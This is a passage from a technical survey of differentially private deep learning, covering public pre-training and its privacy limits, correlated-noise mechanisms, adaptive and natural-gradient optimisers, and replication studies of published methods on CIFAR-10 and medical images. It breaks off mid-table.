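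Pre-training does not always close the gap between private and non-private accuracy. In 2025, Hudişteanu and colleagues compared three private fine-tuning methods at ε = 8 on a small vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet. The best reached 93.8% on CIFAR-10 and 71.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 97.2% and 84.9% without privacy. With a larger transformer, their own method reached 83.6% on CIFAR-100. According to De and colleagues, Bu and colleagues reached 83.0% in 2022 at the much stricter ε = 1, with a large transformer also pre-trained on ImageNet. The choice of pre-trained network seems to matter at least as much as the fine-tuning method.

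### What the guarantee covers

The privacy guarantee is defined by comparing two training runs that use the same public data and differ in one private example, so it doesn't limit what the model reveals about anyone in the public data. For example, a network pre-trained on ImageNet reaches 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, but that guarantee covers only the CIFAR-10 images.

"Public" has a technical meaning here. *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025) informally defines a dataset as public if computing on it uses none of the privacy budget of any private dataset. This definition concerns only privacy accounting, so a dataset can count as public even if the people in it never agreed to its use.

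The guarantee also gives little protection to an example that appears in both datasets, since removing it from D leaves the copy in P. De and colleagues therefore removed images from JFT that duplicated or nearly duplicated ImageNet images. At first they mistakenly compared JFT-300M only with ImageNet's validation images, not its training images. Several results improved when they repeated the experiments with correctly filtered data, perhaps because the filter also removes poor images.

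Such checks are harder for language models, whose training text is often secret or too large to search. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles written after 2020, which its model could not have seen. *SynBench* (2025), a benchmark for private text generation, measures how much of each private dataset appears word for word in a large public web collection. The overlap was relatively high for PSYTAR, a set of patients' comments on psychiatric drugs. On that dataset, a classifier trained on supposedly private synthetic text leaked more about membership than one trained directly on the real comments with DP-SGD at the same ε. The result is consistent with the text generator having already seen some of the comments, but does not prove that it had.

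### Is web data public?

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) make the best-known objection to public pre-training in *Position*. They accept the mathematics but object to calling the resulting models private. Their main example is a hypothetical company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages at ε = 0.1. A man called Peter W. starts typing a sentence about his phone number, and the model correctly completes it. The company can truthfully reply that its guarantee covers only the messages and that Peter's number came from the web. The real GPT-2 did memorise this number, which Peter had once posted alongside some technical documents.

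Other people never chose to publish their data. GPT-2 was also trained on a long political chat log whose participants probably didn't know they were being recorded. Image collections have similar problems. ImageNet contains pictures of children and nudity, and the creators of TinyImages, the source of CIFAR-10, withdrew it because of offensive images.

Tramèr and colleagues reject the objection that the harm occurred when the information went online, not when a model learned from it. They argue that a model can spread the information far beyond its original context, and they compare this to doxing, which harms people even when it only gathers details that were already available. Companies could explain the guarantee better, but Tramèr and colleagues answer that people already struggle to understand differential privacy when all the data are protected, and that a leak from a "private" model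 could damage trust in sound uses such as the census.

Berrada and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. They do not consider this a major limitation, because non-sensitive public datasets are widely available and need not resemble the private data, though they say such datasets must be compiled with care. Their argument is stronger for their X-ray models, which used ImageNet-21K, than for their best ImageNet result, which depended on four billion web images that outsiders cannot inspect. However, ImageNet also contains some sensitive pictures.

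Tramèr and colleagues suggest pre-training on carefully curated data, asking people for consent, or making the pre-training itself differentially private, as Google later did with VaultGemma. The random-process images that Tang and colleagues used contain no personal data, but they lead to much lower accuracy. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) lists a result of 96.7% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 after pre-training on ImageNet, 24 points more than Tang and colleagues reached. The methods also differ in other ways, so not all of the gap comes from the data.

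Model size creates a separate privacy problem. The most accurate pre-trained models are often too large to run on a phone or laptop, so users have to send their data to a company's servers. DP-SGD does not hide this data from the company.

### Do the benchmarks resemble the pre-training data?

Tramèr and colleagues also question whether one can conclude much about private learning from the high accuracies. All ten CIFAR-10 classes also appear in ImageNet, so a network pre-trained on ImageNet has already learned to recognise cats and aeroplanes and mainly has to adapt to smaller pictures. Experiments with JFT and ImageNet are even odder, because they treat ImageNet, which anyone can download, as the private dataset and JFT, which is not publicly available, as the public one.

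A model can even do well without training on any private data. CLIP, which learned to match web images with their captions, classifies 96.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly without training on the dataset, so ε = 0. De and colleagues needed an ε between 4 and 8 to match this. On ImageNet, another such model reached 85.7%, more than De and colleagues' network did at ε = 2. On PCam, a two-class set of medical images, it reached only 59.6%, not far above chance.

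Google Research's *Leveraging transfer learning for large scale differentially private image classification* (2023) explains that ImageNet can stand in for a real private dataset because it is hard enough to require large models and open to all researchers. This justifies using ImageNet to test whether DP-SGD works at scale, but it doesn't justify using it to estimate how much pre-training would help a hospital.

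Berrada and colleagues' X-ray results are a better answer, because chest X-rays look nothing like the photographs in ImageNet-21K. Tramèr and colleagues accept them as evidence that pre-training can work for specialised data, but point out that it is hard to tell how much the pre-training contributed without comparing against a network trained privately from random weights.

Mokhtari and colleagues made that comparison in 2026 on CheXpert and EyePACS, a set of retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease. The table gives the AUC.

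| Dataset | Method | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS | Wide-ResNet, random weights | 55.5% | 57.7% | 62.0% |
| EyePACS | Small network on ScatterNet features | 63.7% | 67.4% | 69.3% |
| EyePACS | Wide-ResNet, pre-trained on ImageNet | 69.3% | 80.8% | 83.6% |
| CheXpert | Wide-ResNet, random weights | 76.9% | 78.7% | 87.3% |
| CheXpert | Small network on ScatterNet features | 78.2% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
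| CheXpert | Wide-ResNet, pre-trained on ImageNet | 78.5% | 82.6% | 87.6% |

Pre-training helps on both CheXpert and EyePACS, but on CheXpert at ε = 1 it beats handcrafted features by only 0.3 points. It helps more at larger privacy budgets, whereas on CIFAR-10 the gain is greatest at small ones. A large CLIP model without fine-tuning scored 59.1% on CheXpert and 50.7% on EyePACS, so neither task is close to solved at ε = 0.

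Mokhtari and colleagues may understate the benefit of public pre-training. They trained every model for 20 passes, mostly with batches of 1,024, and their best CheXpert result at ε = 8 is more than six points below that of Berrada and colleagues, who used a different network, more public images and a more carefully tuned recipe. The gain on CheXpert at ε = 8 over the best network without public data is therefore between 3 and 10 points, depending on the recipe. Public pre-training helps with medical images, but much less than it does with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

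Theory also suggests that similarity between the public and private data matters. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) analyses a simple network whose private data have the same features as the public data, but rotated by some angle. The bound on the test loss after private fine-tuning rises with the angle. *Do You Really Need Public Data?* notes that large public collections of text and images are easy to find, but public data close enough to tables of medical, financial or government records are rare.

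## Correlated noise and adaptive optimisers

A trainer can also change the noise, or the rule that turns noisy gradients into new weights. With correlated noise, each step's noise depends on the noise of earlier steps. Unlike averaging over augmented copies, this needs its own privacy analysis, because the usual accountant assumes that the noise is independent across steps. An optimiser that works only on the noisy gradients needs no new analysis, because it is post-processing.

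### Subtracting part of the earlier noise

In DP-SGD, every step adds fresh noise to the weights, and the noise accumulates. Let z₁ and z₂ be the noise in the first two steps, each with a variance of 1 per coordinate. Their sum has a variance of 2. Kalinin, McKenna and colleagues (2026), in *DP-λCGD*, subtract a fraction λ of each step's noise in the following step, so the two noisy gradients become

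g₁ + z₁ and g₂ + z₂ − λz₁

The total noise is now (1 − λ)z₁ + z₂. With λ = 0.5, its variance is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.

However, anyone who sees both noisy gradients can add λ times the first to the second, which removes z₁ and leaves g₂ + λg₁ + z₂. An example that appears only in the first batch can therefore shift two independently noised values, the first by up to C and the second by up to λC. The combined shift has length up to C·√(1 + λ²), or 1.12C for λ = 0.5, so the noise must be 1.12 times as large for the same guarantee. This raises the total variance from 1.25 to 1.56, still 22% less than with independent noise. In this example, λ = 0.5 minimises the total variance. With λ = 1, the first step's noise cancels completely, but the extra noise needed for privacy raises the variance to 2, the same as with independent noise.

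The gain also disappears if an example is in both batches, because the example can then shift the two values by C and 1.5C. The combined shift has length 1.80C, compared with 1.41C under independent noise. At the same ε, the total variance is about 2% higher than in DP-SGD. Correlated noise therefore works best when an example's appearances are far apart.

### Banded matrix factorisation

More generally, the trainer can correlate noise over T steps by choosing a lower-triangular matrix M and adding M⁻¹Z instead of Z, where the rows of Z are the independent noise vectors. An observer can again undo the mixing by multiplying by M, which gives MG plus the independent noise Z, where the rows of G are the gradients. The sensitivity therefore depends on the columns of M, which describe how one appearance of an example spreads over later steps. In the two-step example, M has rows (1, 0) and (λ,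 1).

Banded matrix factorisation (DP-BandMF), which Choquette-Choo and colleagues introduced in 2023, requires every column of M to have length 1 and any two columns at least b steps apart to be perpendicular. The trainer splits the data into b parts and draws batches from them in turn, so an example can appear only in every b-th step. This prevents the overlap between an example's appearances that cancelled the gain above. An optimisation program then finds the M that satisfies these constraints and leaves the least accumulated noise in the intermediate models.

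Splitting the data weakens the protection from random sampling. A batch of the same size comes from a part with only 1/b of the data, so each example is b times as likely to be selected in every b-th step. Under Sander and colleagues' formula, this requires √b times as much noise. With b = 1 the method is ordinary DP-SGD, and a larger b increases cancellation but weakens the protection from sampling. *Scaling up the Banded Matrix Factorization Mechanism for Differentially Private ML* (McKenna, 2024) describes correlated noise as effective mainly at large ε and with few passes over the data. At large ε, the noise is low enough that sampling adds little protection anyway.

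Correlated methods add more noise per step and cancel it later, so their noise multipliers are not comparable with those of DP-SGD. In one CIFAR-10 experiment at ε = 9, *Back to Square Roots* (2025) lists a noise multiplier of 1.2 for DP-SGD and 2.4 for DP-BandMF.

Correlated noise can also take a lot of memory, since each stored noise vector is as large as the network. According to McKenna, DP-BandMF was impractical beyond about 10,000 steps or 10 million weights until his changes largely removed those limits. Kalinin and colleagues' method uses only the previous step's noise, which it regenerates from the saved state of the random number generator. In their tests, this added at most 4.2% to the running time, whereas keeping the noise in the computer's main memory added up to 78%. *Beyond Square Roots* (2026) generalises their method and reports higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100,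 again with almost no overhead.

Better privacy accounting also improves accuracy. *Near Exact Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2024) assigns each example to a random batch once and reuses the same batches in every pass. Over 100 runs per setting on CIFAR-10, DP-BandMF was never less accurate with this scheme than with the original sampling, and was up to one point more accurate.

### Choosing the correlations from the curvature

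Kalinin and colleagues found that the λ with the least accumulated noise does not always give the most accurate model, and that the best λ depends on the task. In *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature*, Gu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) suggest that this happens because noise in one step moves the weights, so the network computes the next gradient at a different point.

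Take a single weight, with learning rate η and curvature h, the rate at which the gradient changes as the weight moves. The first step's noise displaces the weight by −ηz₁. The next gradient then changes by −ηhz₁, which pushes the weight part of the way back. After two steps the error is

−η · [(1 − ηh − λ)z₁ + z₂]

If ηh = 0.5, half of the first step's noise disappears without any subtraction, and the best λ falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Both values of λ account for the extra noise needed for privacy. Steep directions therefore need less noise cancellation than flat ones, but the same matrix M must be used for every direction.

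Gu and colleagues' method, NoiseCurve, chooses M by its effect on the final loss. For a quadratic loss with curvature μᵢ in direction i and C = 1, the noise raises the expected final loss by

(η²σ²/2) · Σᵢ μᵢ · ‖vᵢM⁻¹‖²

where the row vector vᵢ has the entry (1 − ημᵢ)^(T−t) for step t, the share of that step's noise that survives to the end. NoiseCurve minimises this sum under the same constraints on M as DP-BandMF, so the same privacy analysis applies.

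Gu and colleagues save privacy budget by estimating the curvature on 6,000 public images with random labels. Random labels keep the network uncertain, and they prove for logistic regression that the resulting estimate is an upper bound on the curvature later in training. With CIFAR-10 as the private data, the estimate was an upper bound throughout for their larger network and fell short by at most a factor of 1.25 for a smaller one.

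The table gives their test accuracies on CIFAR-10 after 20 passes with batches of 450. Without privacy, the small network reaches 73.0% and the VGG, an older type of convolutional network, reaches 84.1%.

| Network | ε | DP-SGD | DP-BandMF | NoiseCurve | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 1 | 48.7% | 49.2% | 49.8% | 3 |
| Small network | 2 | 51.8% | 52.2% | 54.1% | 3 |
| Small network | 5 | 54.6% | 55.4% | 58.1% | 3 |
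| VGG | 5 | 62.2% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 6 |
| VGG | 8 | 64.0% | 64.5% | 69.9% | 6 |

On the VGG at ε = 1, NoiseCurve's advantage over DP-BandMF was not significant (p = 0.076 in a paired t-test). At each of ε = 2, 5 and 8, all six NoiseCurve runs beat all six DP-BandMF runs, which would happen once in 924 times if the methods were equally good. On the small network, all three NoiseCurve runs also beat all three DP-BandMF runs, but with three runs per method the p-value cannot fall below 0.05.

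Part of the VGG gain at ε = 8 comes from pre-training on the public images, which helped NoiseCurve but slightly hurt the other two methods. Without pre-training, DP-BandMF reached 65.9% and NoiseCurve 68.2%. With each method at its best, NoiseCurve leads by about 4.0 points instead of 5.5.

DP-BandMF gained little over DP-SGD on CIFAR-10. When Gu and colleagues tuned on the test set, the two methods had identical accuracies at ε = 1 and ε = 2, presumably because the search settled on b = 1. The gain was 4.6 to 9.1 points when they fine-tuned a language model for only three passes over a set of sentence pairs, which fits McKenna's description.

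These gains would probably not carry over in full to De and colleagues' recipe. Gu and colleagues mention neither averaging over augmented copies nor weight averaging, and they specify group normalisation only for the small network. Their DP-SGD baseline of 64.0% at ε = 8 is more than 15 points below the 79.5% of De and colleagues' 16-layer network. Weak baselines are typical of this line of work. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026), for example, tests on CIFAR-10 with a network of six convolutional layers, trained for ten passes in batches of 512.

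Large batches also limit how much of the noise can cancel. Each part of the dataset has to supply a full batch, so DP-BandMF can split CIFAR-10 into at most 12 parts for batches of 4,096 and at most three for batches of 16,384. De and colleagues' runs also made about 200 passes over the data, whereas correlated noise does best with only a few.

### Laplace noise

DP-SGD can also draw its noise from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. The standard analysis of Laplace noise limits the sum of the absolute values of a gradient's coordinates instead of the gradient's length. For a network with n weights, that sum can be up to √n times the length, so clipping has to be far more severe. *LAP2* (Mohammady, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives an accountant for Laplace noise that works with ordinary clipping. In fine-tuning a language model to classify film reviews at ε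 = 0.54, this raised accuracy from 49.0% with the older Laplace method to 87.9%, which is 0.7 percentage points above the 87.2% reached with Gaussian noise.

### When sign-based updates beat DP-SGD

Adaptive optimisers such as Adam give each weight its own step size. *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues, 2026) studies DP-SignSGD, a simpler relative of Adam, because Adam is hard to analyse. DP-SignSGD computes the same noisy gradient as DP-SGD but uses only the sign of each coordinate, so every weight moves up or down by the same fixed amount.

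In the first case, only ε varies, and all other settings, including the learning rate, stay fixed. Halving ε then doubles the standard deviation of the noise. DP-SGD approaches the minimum at the same speed but fluctuates more widely around it. The resulting excess loss is proportional to the variance of the noise, so it grows as 1/ε².

Under DP-SignSGD, more noise makes the signs less reliable but can't make the steps longer. If a coordinate's gradient is 0.1 and the noise has standard deviation 1, the sign is right 54% of the time, and the average movement is 0.08 of a step in the right direction. Doubling the noise lowers these figures to 52% and 0.04, so training is half as fast. The weaker pull towards the minimum also raises the excess loss, but only in proportion to 1/ε. At a quarter of the original ε, the excess loss is about 16 times as high for DP-SGD and four times as high for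 DP-SignSGD.

The comparison also depends on how much gradients vary between examples. Let s² be that variance in their model. If s² is at least as large as the batch size B, DP-SignSGD has the lower excess loss at every ε. Otherwise it wins only below a threshold,

ε* = (C/N) · √( T·B·log(1/δ) / (B − s²) )

Larger batches lower this threshold. Logistic regressions on film reviews and StackOverflow posts matched the predicted 1/ε² and 1/ε curves, and Adam behaved like DP-SignSGD. On the film reviews, raising the batch size from 48 to 80 lowered the threshold as predicted.

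DP-SignSGD's advantage over DP-SGD disappears when the trainer tunes the settings separately for each ε. The best learning rate for DP-SGD is proportional to ε, while DP-SignSGD's hardly depends on it. With these rates, the theoretical error bounds of both methods scale as 1/ε. In the experiments, DP-SGD at first still did much worse at small ε because the search had not included low enough learning rates. It caught up once the search included lower ones. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues suspect that the same mistake explains some earlier reports in favour of adaptive methods.

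The main advantage of adaptive methods is therefore that they are easier to tune, which matters if the hyperparameter search has to count against the privacy budget. These tests used logistic regression, which has no layers to normalise, and they used neither augmented copies nor weight averaging, so they can't show whether the benefits of these techniques add up in an image network.

### Adam and DP-MicroAdam

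Adam divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. DP-SGD's noise adds about the same amount to this average for every weight. When the noise dominates, the divisors are almost equal and Adam loses its main advantage. DP-AdamBC corrects for this by subtracting the noise's expected contribution.

DP-MicroAdam, by Hudişteanu and colleagues, updates only about 1% of the weights in each step, choosing those with the largest noisy gradients. It saves the rest of the gradient in a buffer and adds it to the next step's gradient. A small but consistent signal can then grow until its weight is selected, while the noise partly cancels. These steps are post-processing because they happen after the noise is added.

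The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a 16-layer Wide-ResNet, as the median of three runs.

| ε | DP-Adam | DP-AdamBC | DP-MicroAdam | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.7% | 53.6% | 50.5% | 52.4% |
| 4 | 58.5% | 59.0% | 62.2% | 62.0% |
| 6 | 62.7% | 62.5% | 67.9% | 67.2% |
| 8 | 65.5% | 65.7% | 71.4% | 71.0% |

DP-Adam and DP-AdamBC do about as well as DP-SGD at ε = 2 but fall more than five points behind by ε = 8. The direction of this change matches the theory. DP-MicroAdam shows the opposite pattern, probably because a small privacy budget allows few steps and each step changes very few weights.

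DP-MicroAdam leads DP-SGD by at most 0.7 points, and the lead depends on the noise multiplier σ. At ε = 8, DP-MicroAdam did best with σ = 5 and DP-SGD with σ = 4. With σ = 3, DP-SGD led by 5.3 points.

Both methods used group normalisation, weight standardisation and batches of about 4,096. Hudişteanu and colleagues applied random crops and flips, but they describe no averaging over several copies of each image, and no weight averaging on CIFAR-10. They may therefore have trained with a single random copy of each image per step, which lowered accuracy in De and colleagues' experiments. These results don't show that DP-MicroAdam would improve a baseline whose accuracy is 8.5 points higher.

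On ImageNet, DP-MicroAdam reached 38.1% at ε = 8 with weight averaging but only one copy per image. Hudişteanu and colleagues compare this with De and colleagues' 32.4%, but that result came from a different network. Without a DP-SGD run on the same Wide-ResNet, the optimiser's contribution to the 5.7-point difference is unknown.

*DP-AdamW* (2025) adds weight decay to DP-Adam and reports accuracy gains of up to five points at ε = 3 on a small CIFAR-10 network, enough to beat DP-SGD. But DP-SGD reached only 57.3% on that network, compared with 69.2% on De and colleagues' 16-layer network at the same ε.

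### Private natural gradient descent

A loss surface is usually much steeper in some directions than in others. Gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the steepest direction, so it makes slow progress along the flat ones. Natural gradient descent corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by F⁻¹, the inverse of a matrix that describes the curvature. This could be especially useful in private training, where the number of steps is limited.

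Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Natural Gradient Descent*, estimate F on 500 public images and split the correction into two halves, one before clipping and one after the noise:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (η/B) · F^(−1/2) · [ Σᵢ clip(F^(−1/2)·gᵢ) + σC·ξ ]

Only the second multiplication is post-processing, although Li and colleagues describe both that way. The first doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee because F comes from public images and the multiplication acts on each example separately, before clipping.

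Accuracy depends strongly on where the clipping step is placed. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, clipping between the two halves of the correction gave 67.8%, while clipping after the full correction gave 64.5%. Clipping and adding noise first, then applying the whole correction as pure post-processing, gave 61.3%. This was worse than plain DP-SGD, which reached 65.7%, probably because the full correction amplifies the noise most in flat directions, where F is close to zero. Even the split version needs a lower limit on the curvature values, because training diverged within a few steps without one.

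Estimating F from the private images also worked badly. Using 20% of the privacy budget for this estimate lowered accuracy at ε = 2 to 56.1%.

Unlike the other methods here, private natural gradient descent was compared with a strong baseline. Every method in the comparison used 16 augmented copies per image, weight averaging, group normalisation and batches of 4,096. The DP-SGD baseline reached 80.4% at ε = 8, slightly above the 79.5% that De and colleagues published for the same 16-layer architecture. AdaDPS, the strongest competitor in most settings, uses the same public images to scale each weight's gradient separately. The table gives mean CIFAR-10 accuracy over five runs.

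| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 58.2% | 65.7% | 72.7% | 77.5% | 80.4% |
| AdaDPS | 59.3% | 66.9% | 73.6% | 78.6% | 80.6% |
| Private natural gradient | 60.8% | 67.8% | 74.0% | 78.6% | 81.1% |

The gain over DP-SGD shrinks from 2.6 points at ε = 1 to 0.7 at ε = 8. The standard deviation between runs is about half a point, so the gain at ε = 1 is clearly real, but the gain at ε = 8 is only about twice its standard error. The gain over AdaDPS is 1.5 points at ε = 1 and almost nothing at ε = 6. The gains were larger on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where accuracy rose from 79.3% to 84.7% at ε = 1 and from 88.6% to 92.7% at ε = 8. Here the new optimiser does improve accuracy beyond what augmentation, normalisation and weight averaging achieve.

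Each step takes almost three times as long as a DP-SGD step. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, the method needed 360 steps to match the best accuracy that a DP-SGD network pre-trained on the same 500 images reached in 840, but it took slightly longer overall (3.8 hours against 3.3). On SVHN at ε = 6, it needed a tenth of the steps and less than a third of the time.

On CIFAR-10, better starting weights still improve accuracy more than a better optimiser does. At ε = 1, DP-RandP beats private natural gradient descent by more than 11 points, using the same architecture and no public images. Li and colleagues did not compare against DP-RandP, so whether the two gains would add together if the methods were combined is an open question.

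## Whether the gains survive replication and other datasets

The teams that proposed these methods reported most of the gains described so far, and most of the experiments used CIFAR-10. One later study reran eleven published methods under a shared set of conditions, and another tried De and colleagues' CIFAR-10 recipe on medical images.

### Rerunning eleven published methods

Bao and Bindschaedler searched the literature from 2020 onwards for papers that use DP-SGD, evaluate mainly on images and claim the best results to date. They chose eleven methods that were simple to implement or had public code. Bao is also first author on DP-Mix, one of the eleven, so the rerun of that method is not independent.

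For training from random weights, they used the 16-layer Wide-ResNet at ε = 8 with batches of 4,096 and 200 passes over the data, and ran each method three times. They ran everything in PyTorch, including a translation of De and colleagues' original JAX code. The PyTorch and JAX versions typically differ by one to two points of accuracy, which is more than the gains reported for many new methods.

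Bao and Bindschaedler obtained results consistent with the published ones for all eleven methods, but by their count only seven also showed gains under other conditions. The table gives test accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 unless otherwise noted.

| Method | Result of the rerun | Held up? |
|---|---|---|
| Large batches with more noise | 68.9% at ε = 7.42 (published: 70.1%) | Yes |
| Normalising after ReLU | 74.1%, against 65.7% for the usual order | Yes |
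| Averaging over augmented copies | 77.8%, against 71.7% without | Yes |
| DP-Mix-Self | 78.5%, against 77.8% for plain copies | Yes |
| ScatterNet features | 60.9% at ε = 1, against 56.8% for De and colleagues' recipe | Yes, at small ε |
| Pre-training on random-process images | 72.5% at ε = 1 (published: 72.3%) | Yes |
| Fine-tuning a sparse subset of weights | Better than fine-tuning the whole network on the three original datasets | Yes |
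| ScaleNorm, an extra normalisation layer | Gained 1.0 point with one layer order, lost 1.1 with a better one | No |
| Mixed ghost clipping | No gain on one pre-trained network, a loss of 2.3 points on another (ε = 1) | No |
| Automatic clipping | 98.14% on MNIST, against 98.15% for ordinary clipping | No |
| Fine-tuning the first and last layers | 80.6% on Caltech 256, against 80.7% for the last layer alone | No |

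Matching a published accuracy does not show that the new method caused it. Mixed ghost clipping finds the length of each gradient without storing the gradient. This saves time and memory, but there is no obvious reason it should improve accuracy. The original experiments used only strong pre-trained transformers and included no ablation. With ordinary clipping, Bao and Bindschaedler got the same accuracy from one of these transformers and 97.3% at ε = 1 from another, a new record for CIFAR-10. They set the record by accident, with a good network and a little tuning, and don't consider it a meaningful improvement.

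The count of seven is somewhat generous. Sparse fine-tuning trains the classification layer, the normalisation layers and about 1% of the other weights. In Bao and Bindschaedler's own significance test on CIFAR-10, its gain over fine-tuning the whole network could easily be chance (p = 0.67). On Caltech 256, sparse fine-tuning reached 42.6% accuracy, about half what training only the last layer achieved. Training only the last layer was the safest choice across six datasets, though not always the best. On ISIC 2018, a set of skin lesion images, it reached 67.8%, while fine-tuning the whole network reached 72.3%.

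Four of the eleven teams had published results from single runs. Three of their methods are among the four that failed, and the fourth is sparse fine-tuning.

### Gains at smaller privacy budgets

Sander and colleagues tested their layer order only at ε = 8, but Bao and Bindschaedler found that it also helps at much smaller privacy budgets. The best version normalises after ReLU everywhere except on the shortcuts that carry a block's input past the block. Compared with the usual order, it raised accuracy from 43.1% to 53.0% at ε = 1 and from 25.6% to 32.6% at ε = 0.1.

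The benefit of averaging over augmented copies, by contrast, almost disappears as ε shrinks.

| ε | No augmentation | Plain copies | DP-Mix-Self |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32.2% | 32.4% | 32.6% |
| 0.5 | 47.0% | 49.0% | 49.1% |
| 1 | 52.8% | 56.1% | 57.2% |
| 8 | 71.7% | 77.8% | 78.5% |

At ε = 0.1, the differences are far smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which is more than one point. Averaging reduces the randomness from the choice of crop but not the privacy noise, which probably dominates at such a small budget.

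The reruns also bear on the disagreement about whether augmentation helps a network with the usual layer order. Sander and colleagues had found no gain, but Bao and Bindschaedler found a gain of 3.1 points. For the two orders that normalise after ReLU in the main path, the gains were 4.0 to 6.1 points. Augmentation seems to help with all three orders, but least with the usual one.

Few other combinations of techniques produced additive gains. ScaleNorm changed accuracy by less than half a point when added to augmentation, and mixed ghost clipping slightly reduced the accuracy of the best layer order.

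ScatterNet features again did best at small privacy budgets. They led De and colleagues' recipe by about four points at ε = 1 and ε = 2, tied with it at ε = 4, and trailed it by 6.3 points at ε = 8.

DP-RandP worked almost as well when Bao and Bindschaedler replaced the random-process images with satellite photographs from EuroSAT. At ε = 1, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 70.8% on CIFAR-10 and stayed at about 90.6% on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images. Public images unrelated to the private data can therefore provide useful starting weights.

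### How much results vary between runs

To measure the effect of chance, Bao and Bindschaedler trained the same networks on CIFAR-10 with 500 random seeds. The seed determines the initial weights, the batches and the privacy noise.

| Training | ε | Standard deviation | Best run minus worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| From random weights | No privacy | 0.68 points | 3.6 points |
| From random weights | 8 | 0.93 | 4.5 |
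| From random weights | 1 | 0.81 | 5.5 |
| Fine-tuned transformer | No privacy | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Fine-tuned transformer | 8 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Fine-tuned transformer | 1 | 0.09 | 0.6 |

A single lucky run from random weights can therefore look like a substantial improvement. Fine-tuned networks vary much less.

Bao and Bindschaedler recommend a paired t-test and an effect size d, which is the gain divided by the standard deviation between runs. By their rule of thumb, about 16/d² runs give an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. If the standard deviation is 0.93 points, detecting a gain of one point requires about 14 runs, while three runs are enough to reliably detect only gains above roughly two points. DP-MicroAdam's lead over DP-SGD, at most 0.7 points with three runs each, is well below that. Recipes with weight averaging need fewer runs because their results vary less.

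They also simulated a dishonest comparison between two identical methods. The "new" method got the best three of ten random runs, and the "baseline" got three runs chosen at random. They repeated this 1,000 times with fine-tuned networks. A common informal rule accepts a gain if the ranges within one standard deviation of each average don't overlap. At ε = 1, this rule declared the new method better in 39.7% of the trials. The t-test did so in 18.6%, though it should err about 5% of the time with honestly chosen runs. Without privacy, the figures were 34.5% and 14.1%, so private training makes an existing problem somewhat worse.

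A trainer also cannot keep a seed that works well, because anyone who knows or can guess the seed can recompute the noise, and the privacy guarantee then fails.

More runs take a lot of GPU time. On one A100 GPU, a pass over CIFAR-10 took 8.5 times as long with DP-SGD as with ordinary training, and De and colleagues' augmentation made it another 11 times slower.

Models with similar average accuracy can also disagree about individuals. *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (2023) shows that models trained in the same way, with the same privacy guarantee but different random noise, can give the same person different predictions. The disagreement grows as the privacy guarantee gets stronger, and it affects some people and groups more than others.

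Bao and Bindschaedler turn their findings into a ten-item checklist. To show how widely a method works, researchers should test it both from random weights and on pre-trained networks, across several datasets, architectures and privacy budgets, and together with other techniques. To show that the results are reliable, they should publish their code, report several runs, test for statistical significance, account for the hyperparameter search and include an ablation. None of the eleven teams had counted the search against the privacy budget, and only De et al. and Tang et al. had used a validation set for tuning.

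### Tuning on the test set

Without a validation set, researchers usually choose the settings that do best on the test images, which overstates accuracy. If 20 settings are equally good and accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.93 points, the best of 20 runs will average about 1.7 points above the true accuracy.

Gu and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared NoiseCurve with DP-BandMF. They could match DP-BandMF's published results only by tuning on the test set, which they describe as common in the field. They published both versions of their comparison for the VGG network on CIFAR-10.

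| Method | ε = 5, tuned on validation set | ε = 5, tuned on test set | ε = 8, tuned on validation set | ε = 8, tuned on test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 62.2% | 63.4% | 64.0% | 65.1% |
| DP-BandMF | 63.3% | 65.6% | 64.5% | 67.2% |
| NoiseCurve | 65.8% | 68.2% | 69.9% | 72.0% |

Tuning on the test set raises every method's reported accuracy, but by different amounts. At ε = 8, it increases DP-BandMF's lead over DP-SGD from 0.5 to 2.1 points, possibly because DP-BandMF has an extra setting to tune, the width of the band, and so more chances to fit the test images. NoiseCurve has the same extra setting, and its lead over DP-SGD grows by about a point.

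The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because the runs tuned on the test set also trained on all 50,000 images instead of 45,000. But the extra data should help all three methods, so it doesn't easily explain why DP-BandMF gained more than twice as much as DP-SGD. A published lead of one or two points could come largely from how the researchers chose their settings.

### The CIFAR-10 recipe on medical images

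Mokhtari and colleagues chose CheXpert and EyePACS because medical images are sensitive and look very different from the photographs in the usual benchmarks. CheXpert has about 224,000 chest X-rays, which the model checks for five conditions, and EyePACS has about 35,000 retinal photographs for training.

They repeated De and colleagues' ablation in the same order at ε = 3, but trained small classifiers on the output of fixed feature extractors (ScatterNet and three versions of CLIP) instead of training a Wide-ResNet from random weights. Every run lasted 20 passes over the training data and used Adam with a default learning rate of 0.001. They searched for the best clipping norm and averaged the results of three runs.

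The table gives results for a small convolutional network on ScatterNet features, the only model in the ablation that could use all five techniques. The CIFAR-10 figures are accuracies and the medical figures are AUCs.

| Change | CIFAR-10 | CheXpert | EyePACS |
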